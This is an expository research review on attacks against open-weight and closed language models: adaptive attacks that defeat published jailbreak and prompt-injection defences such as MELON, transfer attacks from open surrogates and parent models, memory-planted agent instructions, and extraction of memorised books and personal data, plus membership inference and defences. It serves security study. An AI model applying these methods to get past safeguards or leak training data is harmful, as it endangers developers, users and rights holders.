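Developers often add other protections around a model, such as special instructions or a second model that screens its inputs and outputs. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, usually after trying a fixed list of old attacks or running a standard attack program with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and used a generous budget. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

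One defence let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. Keeping the design private did not help much. Google's proprietary detector, Model Armor, failed more than 90% of the time, as did two detectors with published weights.

Hardly any of this depended on gradients. Nasr and colleagues chose from four kinds of attack: gradient search, a language model trained by trial and error to write attacks, an evolutionary search over prompts, and a public competition with more than 500 participants. On the one defence for which they report both methods, gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and the trained language model 98%. On a selection of the tasks, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the competition participants collectively succeeded every time.

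Their test of a defence called MELON comes closest to measuring how much knowing a defence's design helps an attacker. MELON protects an agent that reads documents or emails that may contain hidden commands. It runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless task in place of the user's request. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the command probably came from the document, and MELON raises an alarm. The evolutionary search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how it worked. With full information from the paper and the code, the search found inputs that made the agent behave differently in the second run, and it succeeded 95% of the time.

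Knowing the design therefore reduced the share of failed attacks from 24% to 5%. The attackers benefited from a description of the safeguard, which is part of the pipeline, so a developer could publish or withhold it whether or not the weights were released. MELON's harmless task is also a kind of secret, and its owner could quickly change the wording. New wording alone would probably not have stopped this attack, though, because it exploited the kind of task that MELON used.

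Nasr and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs in assuming that the attacker knows the design, and they do not count the computation an attack needs as protection unless it is enormous. In their view, a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours is not secure in the cryptographer's sense. By this standard, even the 256,000 runs of GCG do not count as protection.

### Attackers who do not compute gradients

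Some security practitioners think this line of research focuses on the wrong kind of attacker. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals choose the cheapest method that works, and that guessing usually works. The same researchers carried out the study of crudely altered phishing pages that NIST cites. In a discussion quoted in the paper, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a similar point. He said that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale pattern costs more than calculating an evasive input.

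Apruzzese and colleagues also analysed a 2021 contest in which participants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven closed detectors would miss them. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners used 320 queries, about a tenth of the number needed to measure one gradient for a 32-by-32 picture through queries alone. They needed so few because they knew a great deal about how web pages work. The winning team of two took 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did, while a single person who used 608 queries finished in 12 days.

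This evidence shows that attackers can manage without gradients, but not that they would ignore them if they had the weights. The criminals in the phishing study could not have computed exact gradients, because they did not have the detector's weights. The researchers also searched only among pages that the detector had been unsure about, so they would have missed any attack that made it confidently wrong, as a well-computed one might have. They say they cannot rule out gradient methods even for the pages they did find. The study is also four years old and concerns spam and phishing, where a cheap trick can be profitable even if it often fails.

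There is more recent evidence that simple methods work against language models. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, a study for the technology company Cisco, Chang and Conley (2025) attacked eight open-weight models without using their weights. Single prompts succeeded 13.11% of the time on average, and conversations over several turns 64.21%. The success rate for conversations ranged from 25.86% against Google's Gemma 3 1B to 92.78% against Mistral Large 2. Chang and Conley attribute Gemma's low rate to Google's emphasis on safety. Its small size may also have helped, because a model with only a billion weights is less able to follow a long and devious conversation.

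The exact figures deserve some caution because Cisco sells this kind of testing and used a language model to judge success. Chang and Conley tested no closed models, so their results do not show that open models are easier to manipulate through conversation than closed ones. The results do show that an attacker can often manipulate an open model this way without examining its weights.

### How much of the risk comes from the weights

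The weights make a large difference in attacks on image classifiers and other systems whose inputs an attacker can adjust smoothly, because they replace a search through thousands of possible changes with a short calculation. For jailbreaks of language models, the weights have so far added little to what patient people and automated searches achieve without them. Most of the experiments on unlearning suggest that the weights matter much more when a developer has tried to suppress knowledge that remains in the model. In that case the attacker can also retrain the model, which requires no clever prompt.

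Having the weights helps even attackers who don't use gradients, because they can test inputs without being observed. A service can notice thousands of strange requests and close the account. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook's spam defences begin by blocking automated traffic before it reaches any content filter. Neither measure can stop an attacker from testing inputs on their own copy of a model. If a shop has built its sales agent on an unmodified open model, the attacker can test inputs privately and send the shop only the one that worked.

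Weights could also become more useful to attackers after their release. Nasr and colleagues found gradient attacks on text unreliable in 2025, but anyone who invents a better one can use it on every model whose weights are already public. A developer who releases weights because these attacks are unreliable is assuming they won't improve.

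## Carrying attacks from a released model to closed ones

An attacker who wants to fool a closed model can compute the attack on an open one and hope it also works on the closed one. Researchers call this a transfer attack, with the open model as the surrogate and the closed model as the target. When transfer works, a developer who publishes weights also creates a risk for other companies' closed models, including some not yet built.

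### Why models share weaknesses

Take again the image filter with 3,072 weights of equal size, whose score an attacker who had those weights could lower by 0.96. Now suppose the attacker has a different filter, whose weights have the same sign as the target's for a share a of the pixel values. Changes computed on this surrogate lower the target's score wherever the signs agree and raise it wherever they differ, so the score falls by

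(2a − 1) × 0.96.

If the signs agree for three quarters of the values, the attack keeps half its strength and is still 28 times as effective as random changes. If they agree only half the time, as they would by chance, the attack loses all its strength. The attacker can therefore use a model that is similar enough to the target instead of the target's exact weights.

Models often become similar because developers train them on the same data. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained ten image classifiers of the same design on the same pictures, starting each from different random weights. Small changes computed to fool some of the classifiers fooled the others about as often, or slightly less often. Models of different designs can also learn the same patterns. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language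 Models* (2025) cites earlier research which found that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that help a model predict the right answer but that a small change to the input can reverse.

Gupta and colleagues also give a short proof of when transfer should fail. They treat a model as a function that turns an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x), called its representation, and then takes a weighted sum of them:

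f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second model might represent the same information as Q⁻¹φ(x), for some invertible matrix Q, and have final weights Qᵀw. The matrices cancel, so both models give the same output for every input, and any altered input harms both equally. But if an attacker instead adds a change δ to each model's representation, the first model's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, which is usually a different amount. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the strongest such attack on the first model typically has about 1/√H as much effect on the second, and is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. For H = 4,096, a common size in small language models, 1/√H is less than 2%.

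The experiments by Gupta and colleagues fit this account. A soft prompt is a string of internal numbers that no typed text corresponds to. Their soft prompts broke the model they were made for but hardly ever another one. Strings of ordinary text did carry over between models that accept both pictures and text, though success rates on a new model ranged from 0 to 100%. They seemed to work better when the two models were built on the same language model.

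Real models never compute exactly the same function, so how similar they are matters. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They measured two models' similarity by how often the same harmless prompts were close together in both models' internal representations. The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many jailbreaks, but no very similar pair had weak transfer.

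### Training a surrogate

An attacker who cannot find a model that resembles the target can try to make one, most directly by training it on the same data. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, point out that a transfer attack requires only the training data, which is often public, and not the target's weights or any queries to it. Open data can therefore help an attacker even if the weights stay closed.

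Publishing the training data of a small image classifier is a serious risk. Training a surrogate on it is cheap, and Gupta and colleagues' results with ten networks suggest that the surrogate would be nearly as useful to an attacker as the target itself. Few attackers could afford to train a language model the size of the larger Apertus, and it is less clear how well a much smaller surrogate would work. In practice, developers who publish their data also publish their weights, so nobody needs a surrogate to attack their models. The data is more useful for attacking closed models that other companies train on the same public collections.

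Attackers can also train a surrogate on the target's answers. For each of three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues collected one model's replies to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained the other, from a different family, to imitate them. In the largest pair, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 14B, the similarity between the two models rose from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. After this training, jailbreaks computed on the imitator worked better on the original in all three pairs.

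The imitator was not trained on any of the original's replies to harmful requests, so a company that watches its service for such requests would see none until the attacker sent the finished jailbreak. The company might notice the number of requests, but 52,000 is far fewer than the 16 million exchanges in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported. All the models in this experiment were open, so it does not show how much imitation would help against a commercial service with its own filters.

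### Weaknesses that fine-tuned models inherit

Many companies build a product by fine-tuning an open model on private data. Outsiders never see the new weights, but anyone can download the original model. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how much access to the original model helps an attacker. They fine-tuned eight open chat models on each of five datasets, two of general instructions, two of programming tasks and one of mathematics. The 40 resulting models still refused nearly all harmful requests. The attacker had only the original model's weights, could not query the fine-tuned model before the attack, and knew nothing about its training data.

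Tan and colleagues first tested GCG, the gradient search for jailbreak strings. Against a fine-tuned model, strings computed on its parent worked clearly better than strings computed on unrelated models. They then designed a stronger attack that searches for weaknesses likely to survive fine-tuning. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which each attack succeeded, as judged by a language model and averaged over the five descendants. A prompt computed on the parent counts as a success only if it broke both the parent and the descendant.

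| Parent | GCG with the descendant's own weights | GCG with only the parent's weights | Stronger attack with only the parent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.4% | 24.4% | 69.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.6% | 9.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.8% | 12.4% | 75.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.8% | 17.2% | 89.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 48.4% | 17.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.0% | 30.0% | 86.2% |
| Gemma 7B | 65.0% | 24.4% | 67.2% |
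| Baichuan 2 7B | 70.2% | 39.6% | 85.6% |

GCG's average success rate fell from 49.8% to 21.9% when it had to work from the parent model. The stronger attack averaged 75.9%, while the best of four methods that ignored the parent averaged 17.1%. For these models, knowing the parent helped an attacker a great deal if the attack made good use of it.

Keeping the fine-tuning data secret gave little protection. Tan and colleagues prepared the stronger attack on other descendants of the same parent, and it worked about equally well against one programming model whether or not those models included another programming model. The attack still succeeded 54 to 76% of the time against models further trained on human preferences, which developers do to make models safer. On two models with 70 billion weights, the rates were 52 to 64%. Those two had only been fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original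 weights and trains a small addition, so the result may not hold for large models that a company has retrained in full.

Hiding which open model a product is based on would help only partly. The stronger attack usually worked best when developed on the true parent, but it often succeeded more than 60% of the time when developed on an unrelated model. These targets were also fairly easy to break. For example, a different attack with direct access to the descendants of DeepSeek 7B succeeded every time.

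When fine-tuning an open model, a developer can try to keep it from inheriting the base model's weaknesses. In the experiments in *Snare* (2026), strings computed on a base model stopped working on descendants fine-tuned with a purpose-built defence. Tan and colleagues propose a simpler defence, PGP-Guard. Before fine-tuning its copy of the open model as usual, the developer secretly uses a random key to reorder some of the internal units and rescale others in ways that cancel out, so the model's answers stay the same. Across four model families, this cut the stronger attack's average success rate from 75.4% to 25.2%. None of six existing defences got that rate below 47% on any family.

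It is not obvious why this works. The rearranged copy gives the same answer as the public model to every input, so a prompt that breaks the public model also breaks the copy. Any protection has to come from the fine-tuning, which can change the copy differently because it starts from different weights. Reordering the units should not cause this difference, because ordinary training doesn't depend on their order, so the rescaling presumably does.

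Tan and colleagues tested an attacker who guesses keys at random, and the best of ten guesses had an average success rate of 29.9%. A harder test would be an attacker who looks for prompts that work on many differently rearranged copies. Tan and colleagues accept that anyone who obtained the protected weights could work out a key close to the real one.

### Transfer to frontier models

Tan and colleagues mostly targeted small models. Text attacks computed on open models have had much less success against the leading closed models of 2025 and 2026.

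In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) studied hidden commands aimed at agents that handle email, bank accounts, travel bookings and workplace chat. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the command, for example by sending an email, so they did not need a language model to judge the results. They used GCG to compute attacks on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, and replayed the successful ones on seven other models. Some attacks were tailored to a single task, and others were meant to work on many.

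| Target | Tailored attacks | General attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the surrogate itself) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The attacks retained much of their effectiveness within the Qwen family, even on a model almost 60 times as large, but nearly always failed on models outside it. Attackers who could query GPT-5 directly did better than those who transferred attacks to it, and they needed no weights. In that experiment, another language model wrote and refined the hidden commands, which succeeded in 4.7% of attempts and worked at least once on 30% of the tasks.

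Related models can share weaknesses, so a developer that publishes its small models and sells access to its largest one should worry more about transfer than a developer whose models are all closed. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) provides further evidence of shared weaknesses, although both models it compared are closed. Its attacks, which plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory, were tuned on GPT-5-mini and replayed on GPT-5. The success rate fell from 80% to 70% with one memory system and from 85% to zero with another.

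An attack can fail to transfer because the target is better defended, rather than because of the surrogate. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), GCG strings carried over from open models succeeded 31.33% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5. Two black-box attacks also fell to zero on GPT-5, from 41.00% and 43.33% on GPT-4.1. GPT-5 was harder to attack partly because a separate filter stopped harmful answers that the model had already begun to write. A newer method from the same paper still succeeded 18.67% of the time on GPT-5.

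In a public competition reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), attacks transferred better from well-protected models to weakly protected ones than in the other direction. None of the attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that are only just good enough to beat a weak model tend to fail on a strong one, so weakly protected open models are poor surrogates for well-protected closed ones. If this pattern holds, releasing a well-protected open model gives attackers a better surrogate for developing attacks on closed models.

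Image attacks transfer more easily, at least when the attacker only wants the target model to misread the image. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) describes small changes to an image, computed on open models, that make a model interpret it as a different image chosen by the attacker. These changes succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7, so the newer version was no more resistant to them. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) also reports successful transfer to closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

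Two research groups had earlier failed to carry image jailbreaks, which are pictures that make a model break its rules, from one open model to another. This puzzle led Gupta and colleagues to their proof. They suggest that many such models are language models with an image reader attached, so a picture acts on the language model like a change to its internal numbers. By contrast, an attack that makes a model misread a picture only has to fool the image reader, and image readers may resemble one another more closely than the language models' internals do.

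Some jailbreaks that use pictures do work on closed models. In *PHANTOM*, Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues (2026) prepared pairs of pictures and prompts against open models and replayed them on closed ones. One kind of attack succeeded 84.64% of the time on GPT-5.5 but only 14.64% on Claude Opus 4.8. Another succeeded 83.16% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 78.45% on Claude Opus 4.8. The most effective kinds put the harmful request into the picture as text, which requires no access to model weights, so these rates are poor evidence that open models endanger closed ones. The harmfulness ratings also came from an automated judge, and Gallivanone and colleagues advise using the rates only to compare models.

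### Disclosing whether a model is defended

If well-protected models make better surrogates for well-protected targets, an attacker would want to know how well protected the target is. Fenaux and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps in attacks on image classifiers. They collected 181 public models, some ordinary and some with a defence such as adversarial training. They used 18 of these as surrogates to compute altered pictures with nine attacks, then tried the pictures on the other models. Half of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and the other half used ImageNet, which has larger pictures in 1,000 classes.

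Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks worked best when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, attacks from undefended surrogates raised the error rate of undefended targets by an average of 71.4 percentage points, compared with 19.3 for attacks from defended surrogates. Against defended targets, attacks from defended surrogates were more effective, raising the error rate by 8.1 points, compared with 2.5 for attacks from undefended surrogates.

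A real attacker would choose the best of the nine attacks. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack from an undefended surrogate added 4.61 points to the error rate, while the best from a defended surrogate added 17.19, or 3.73 times as much. Earlier benchmarks used only undefended surrogates, which made defended models look safer than they were. Attackers only had to know whether the target had a defence. The surrogate did not need the same one, and a more robust surrogate was not reliably better.

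A developer might therefore benefit from keeping it secret. Fenaux and colleagues treated this as a game between an attacker, who picks a surrogate, and a defender, who picks a model to deploy. The table shows the share of ImageNet pictures that the target misclassifies under the VNI-FGSM attack.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

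If the defender must announce its choice before the attacker moves, the attacker uses a surrogate of the same type as the announced model. The error rate is 58.16% when both are undefended and 36.41% when both are defended, so the defender chooses the defended model.

If the defender can hide its choice, it does slightly better by mixing the two. Let q be the probability that it uses the undefended model. The expected error rate is

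58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

if the attacker uses an undefended surrogate, and

34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

if the attacker uses a defended one. The attacker will choose whichever is larger. As q increases, the first rate rises and the second falls, so the defender does best where they are equal:

29.72q = 6.40, which gives q ≈ 0.2153.

The defender should use the undefended model 21.53% of the time, which makes the error rate 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. By the same calculation, the attacker should use an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time. Having to announce the choice raises the defender's error rate by 0.34 points to 36.41%, or about 17 more errors on the 5,000 test pictures.

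Fenaux and colleagues repeated this for all nine attacks on both sets of pictures. The defender lost between 0.02 and 1.04 points from disclosure in 11 of the 18 cases and nothing in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost nothing on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can harm security and that hiding the defence benefits the defender.

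The effect in the paper's data is very small. In the ImageNet example, replacing one defended surrogate with another changed the error rate by 0.36 points, slightly more than the entire effect of disclosure. Defended models also get 28.34% of these pictures wrong when nobody attacks them, compared with 24.22% for undefended ones. Using the undefended model about a fifth of the time would therefore lower the error rate on ordinary pictures by nearly a full point, which is more than it lowers the rate under attack.

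The security lost through disclosure also depends on the game's rule that a defender who discloses anything must commit to a single model. A defender could instead publish the two probabilities and draw a model at random for each picture. An attacker who knows that q is 0.2153 still gets 36.07% with either surrogate, so publishing the probabilities doesn't help the attacker. Only the result of each draw has to stay secret, which Kerckhoffs's principle allows, as it does for other random numbers drawn afresh for every input.

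Keeping secret whether a model is defended helps more against an attacker who guesses wrong. An attacker who assumes that the ImageNet target is undefended will use an undefended surrogate and get 30.01% instead of 36.41%. But an attacker who has seen the table would choose a defended surrogate about 95% of the time without being told whether the target is defended, and could download one from a public collection.

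The game concerns a single fact about a model, and other disclosures can cost much more, as the full design of MELON did.

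## Extracting training data and copying models

Extraction takes something valuable out of a model, whereas jailbreaks and altered pictures make it give a bad output. Open weights make it easier to recover training data from a model. They also remove any reason to copy the model through its answers, because anyone can download it.

### The probability of repeating a passage

A language model has memorised a passage if training stored it in the weights in some form, so that the model gives it a much higher probability than similar text that was not in its training data. To test for this, researchers usually take 100 tokens of training data, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50. Fifty tokens is about 37 words, long enough that an exact match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

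Call the passage z and its tokens z_1 to z_100. The probability that the model continues the first half with exactly the second half is

p_z = P(z_51 | z_1 … z_50) × P(z_52 | z_1 … z_51) × … × P(z_100 | z_1 … z_99).

Suppose the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.95. Then p_z = 0.95^50, or about 0.077. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p_z)^n,

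which reaches 90% after 29 attempts. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.3, p_z is about 7 × 10^−27, and an attacker would need some 3 × 10^26 attempts for the same chance.

Someone with the weights can calculate p_z by running the model once over the passage and multiplying the 50 probabilities. A customer of a service that returns only text can't do this. According to *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), OpenAI's interface can return probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, but not for GPT-5, and Anthropic's returns none. If p_z is 0.1%, that customer needs 2,302 requests for a 90% chance of seeing the passage even once. Checking *The Great Gatsby*, with a new passage starting every ten characters, takes about 27,000 runs with the weights and about 62 million requests without them.

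This helps an author or auditor more than a thief, because calculating p_z requires already having the passage. A thief who wants an unknown phone number has to make the model write it. Having the weights also helps with that, because the thief can work unobserved, switch off any output filter and choose how the model picks its tokens. One method, beam search, tracks several likely continuations at once instead of drawing each token at random. It can often recover a passage almost word for word in one try when random sampling would need about a thousand.

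### Books in open models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books shared by torrent that several developers used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages, counting a passage as memorised if the model would reproduce it with a probability (p_z) of at least 0.1%. But the share varied enormously between books. The table shows, for three models trained on Books3, how much of two novels lies in passages that the model would reproduce with at least the given probability.

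| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
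| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The researchers then got Llama 3.1 70B to write out nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book from the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. D", using beam search and about 100 lines of standard code. Their only other step was to insert the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped.

Famous books are probably the worst case, because copies and quotations of them appear all over the internet. *Memorization* (Ma, Domingo and colleagues, 2025) tested a Llama model on 32 older books and found a correlation of 0.5 between how much of a book the model could reproduce and how many readers had rated the book online. A phone number that appears on a single web page is therefore likely to be much safer than *Harry Potter*, but not completely safe. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) counts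 phone numbers and email addresses among the things models can leak.

Developers train chat models not to recite their training data, but this seems to hide the memorised text without removing it. When Ma and colleagues first tested the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B on nine books, it could reproduce almost nothing from them. After they fine-tuned it on 500 passages from other books, its recall of five of the nine rose sharply, to around 90% for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They compared only 30 tokens at a time, which is less strict than the usual test. But Project Gutenberg, the online library that supplied the books, had added two of the nine only after the cutoff for the model's training data. Recall of those two stayed low, so good guessing is unlikely to explain the sharp rises.

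### Books in closed models

Keeping the weights private does not prevent extraction. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four closed models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 simply complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers tried random variations of the instruction until one worked. After that they just kept asking for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

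| Model | Variations tried | Share of the book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. Most attempts on other books recovered 10% or less. As expected, the method failed completely on a novel published after the models were trained.

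The experiments date from August and September 2025, and the companies have since released newer models. Ahmed and colleagues warned the four developers and waited 90 days before publishing, but the method still worked on some of the systems when that period ended. The developer of a closed model can still add filters, watch for people who ask the model to continue hundreds of times, or withdraw it. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, a refusal that a user could have trained away if the model had been open.

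### Memory or a good guess

A model can also produce a passage from its training data because the passage is predictable. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers can rule this out only by running the same test on comparable text the model has never seen. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the older passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, which it could not have memorised. About 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore false positives. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

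*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models, including closed ones whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service, can reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, and that the prompts contained detailed summaries of the passages the models were supposed to remember. The same measure still gave 19.4% for *The Handmaid's Tale* in a control experiment with GPT-4o fine-tuned on invented stories. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can bring out memorised text and that the longest matches, up to about 460 words, are real. He also co-wrote the study of Wikipedia passages and the two that recovered *Harry Potter* from open and closed models.

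Comparing text a model may have trained on with text it has not seen can also reveal memorisation that earlier tests missed. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired older books with recent, unseen ones by the same writers. They counted a passage from an older book as memorised if Llama 3.1 70B gave it a higher probability than any original passage in the recent book. This threshold ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21 across the pairs. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. An attacker making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10^−21.

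They therefore propose calling a passage extractable only if it passes the comparison and an attacker could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts. The passage with a probability of 0.3 per token in the example above could count as memorised under the lowest of these thresholds, although nobody could extract it by random sampling. Detecting memorisation this weak requires exact token probabilities, so publishing the weights lets people measure more memorisation than attackers can exploit.

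### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference attacks test whether a developer trained on a record the attacker already has. They work because a model usually predicts its training text slightly better than similar text it wasn't trained on. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models the same way as the target, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target resembles more.

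Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained over 4,000 small language models to find out how well such attacks can work. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest, which had a billion weights. When they trained another model with two passes over half as much data, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

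These attacks need the model's loss, which an attacker can calculate from output probabilities. Having the weights as well adds little. Zingg and colleagues conclude from earlier research that membership inference is only marginally stronger against open-weight models than against closed ones. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack that uses only the model's text output and matches or beats the best white-box attacks. *G-Drift MIA* (2026) argues for using the model's internals because gradients and internal states gave clearly better results on older image classifiers, but it concedes that existing white-box attacks are often only modestly accurate. For now, the weights mainly save effort. The text-only attack in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) has to query a service repeatedly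 to get an estimate that token probabilities would give in one pass.

An open pipeline could be more useful than the weights here, because the attacker's reference models have to imitate the target's training.

Fine-tuned models leak more, according to Zingg and colleagues. A likely reason is that developers often train on a small dataset several times, which fits what Hayes and colleagues found with a second pass. A hospital that fine-tunes an open model on patient records and publishes the result therefore takes a greater risk than the original developer did with web text. It can reduce this risk by using standard methods to prevent overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that these methods remove much of a leading attack's advantage without making the model less accurate.

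That study also tested the attack when few of the candidate records had been in the training data, which makes a positive result much less reliable. Suppose an attack correctly flags 10% of the records that were in the training data (members) and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If half of the candidates are members, 91% of the flagged records are members, but that share falls to 9% if only one candidate in a hundred is a member.

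### Publishing the training data

Once a developer has published its data, nobody needs to extract it from the model or infer who is in it. Anyone can search the data for a name, an address or a chapter of a novel, and those who downloaded it can keep their copies after the developer takes it down. Extraction remains useful only for data the developer held back, such as the data NVIDIA had no right to redistribute.

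Publishing training data also increases a developer's legal risk. Zingg and colleagues point out that it gives copyright holders indisputable proof that the developer used their work, which is harder to get when the data is closed. RedPajama, a public training collection, lost its books section after reports of copyright infringement. According to Zingg and colleagues, such risks have already led developers to publish less of their data.

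The law is unsettled. In June 2025, US judges ruled in cases against Anthropic and Meta that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The case against Anthropic ended in a class settlement, which the court approved in July 2026. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy, but that decision was under appeal in January 2026.

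If other courts agree with the German one, open weights will carry a legal risk of their own. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues warn that every download of Llama 3.1 70B might then count as distributing a copy of *Harry Potter*. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work and lets courts order infringing copies destroyed. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open-weight models more harshly than closed ones, but think lawmakers might reasonably withhold protection from developers whose choices greatly increased memorisation.

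### Protecting data before training

A developer who plans to release weights has to protect the data before or during training, because people who run the model locally can bypass any output filter. Zingg and colleagues review four ways to do this, all of which have drawbacks or gaps.

Deduplication removes repeated passages, which makes the model less likely to memorise them, though it still can. Scrubbing deletes names, numbers and other personal details, and is the only one of the four methods that also protects people when the developer publishes the data. It misses some details and removes some useful text, and models can still infer private facts from text that looks harmless. The goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model is never trained to predict a full passage. It still repeats some text word for word, but less often.

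Differential privacy is the only one of these defenses with a mathematical guarantee. In its simplest form, adding or removing any one record can change the probability of any outcome of training by at most a factor of e^ε. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7, so an attacker learns little from the model about whether a given record was in the training data. The guarantee covers one record at a time. If a phone number appears in 20 records, the factor for all 20 is e^(20ε), or almost half a billion when ε is 1. Differential privacy also makes training expensive and the model's answers noticeably worse.

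### Copying closed models

An attacker can calculate a simple closed model's exact weights from its outputs. For the image filter with 3,072 weights, this takes 3,073 exact scores. People who copy a large language model copy its behaviour rather than its weights, using distillation, which means training their own model on its answers.

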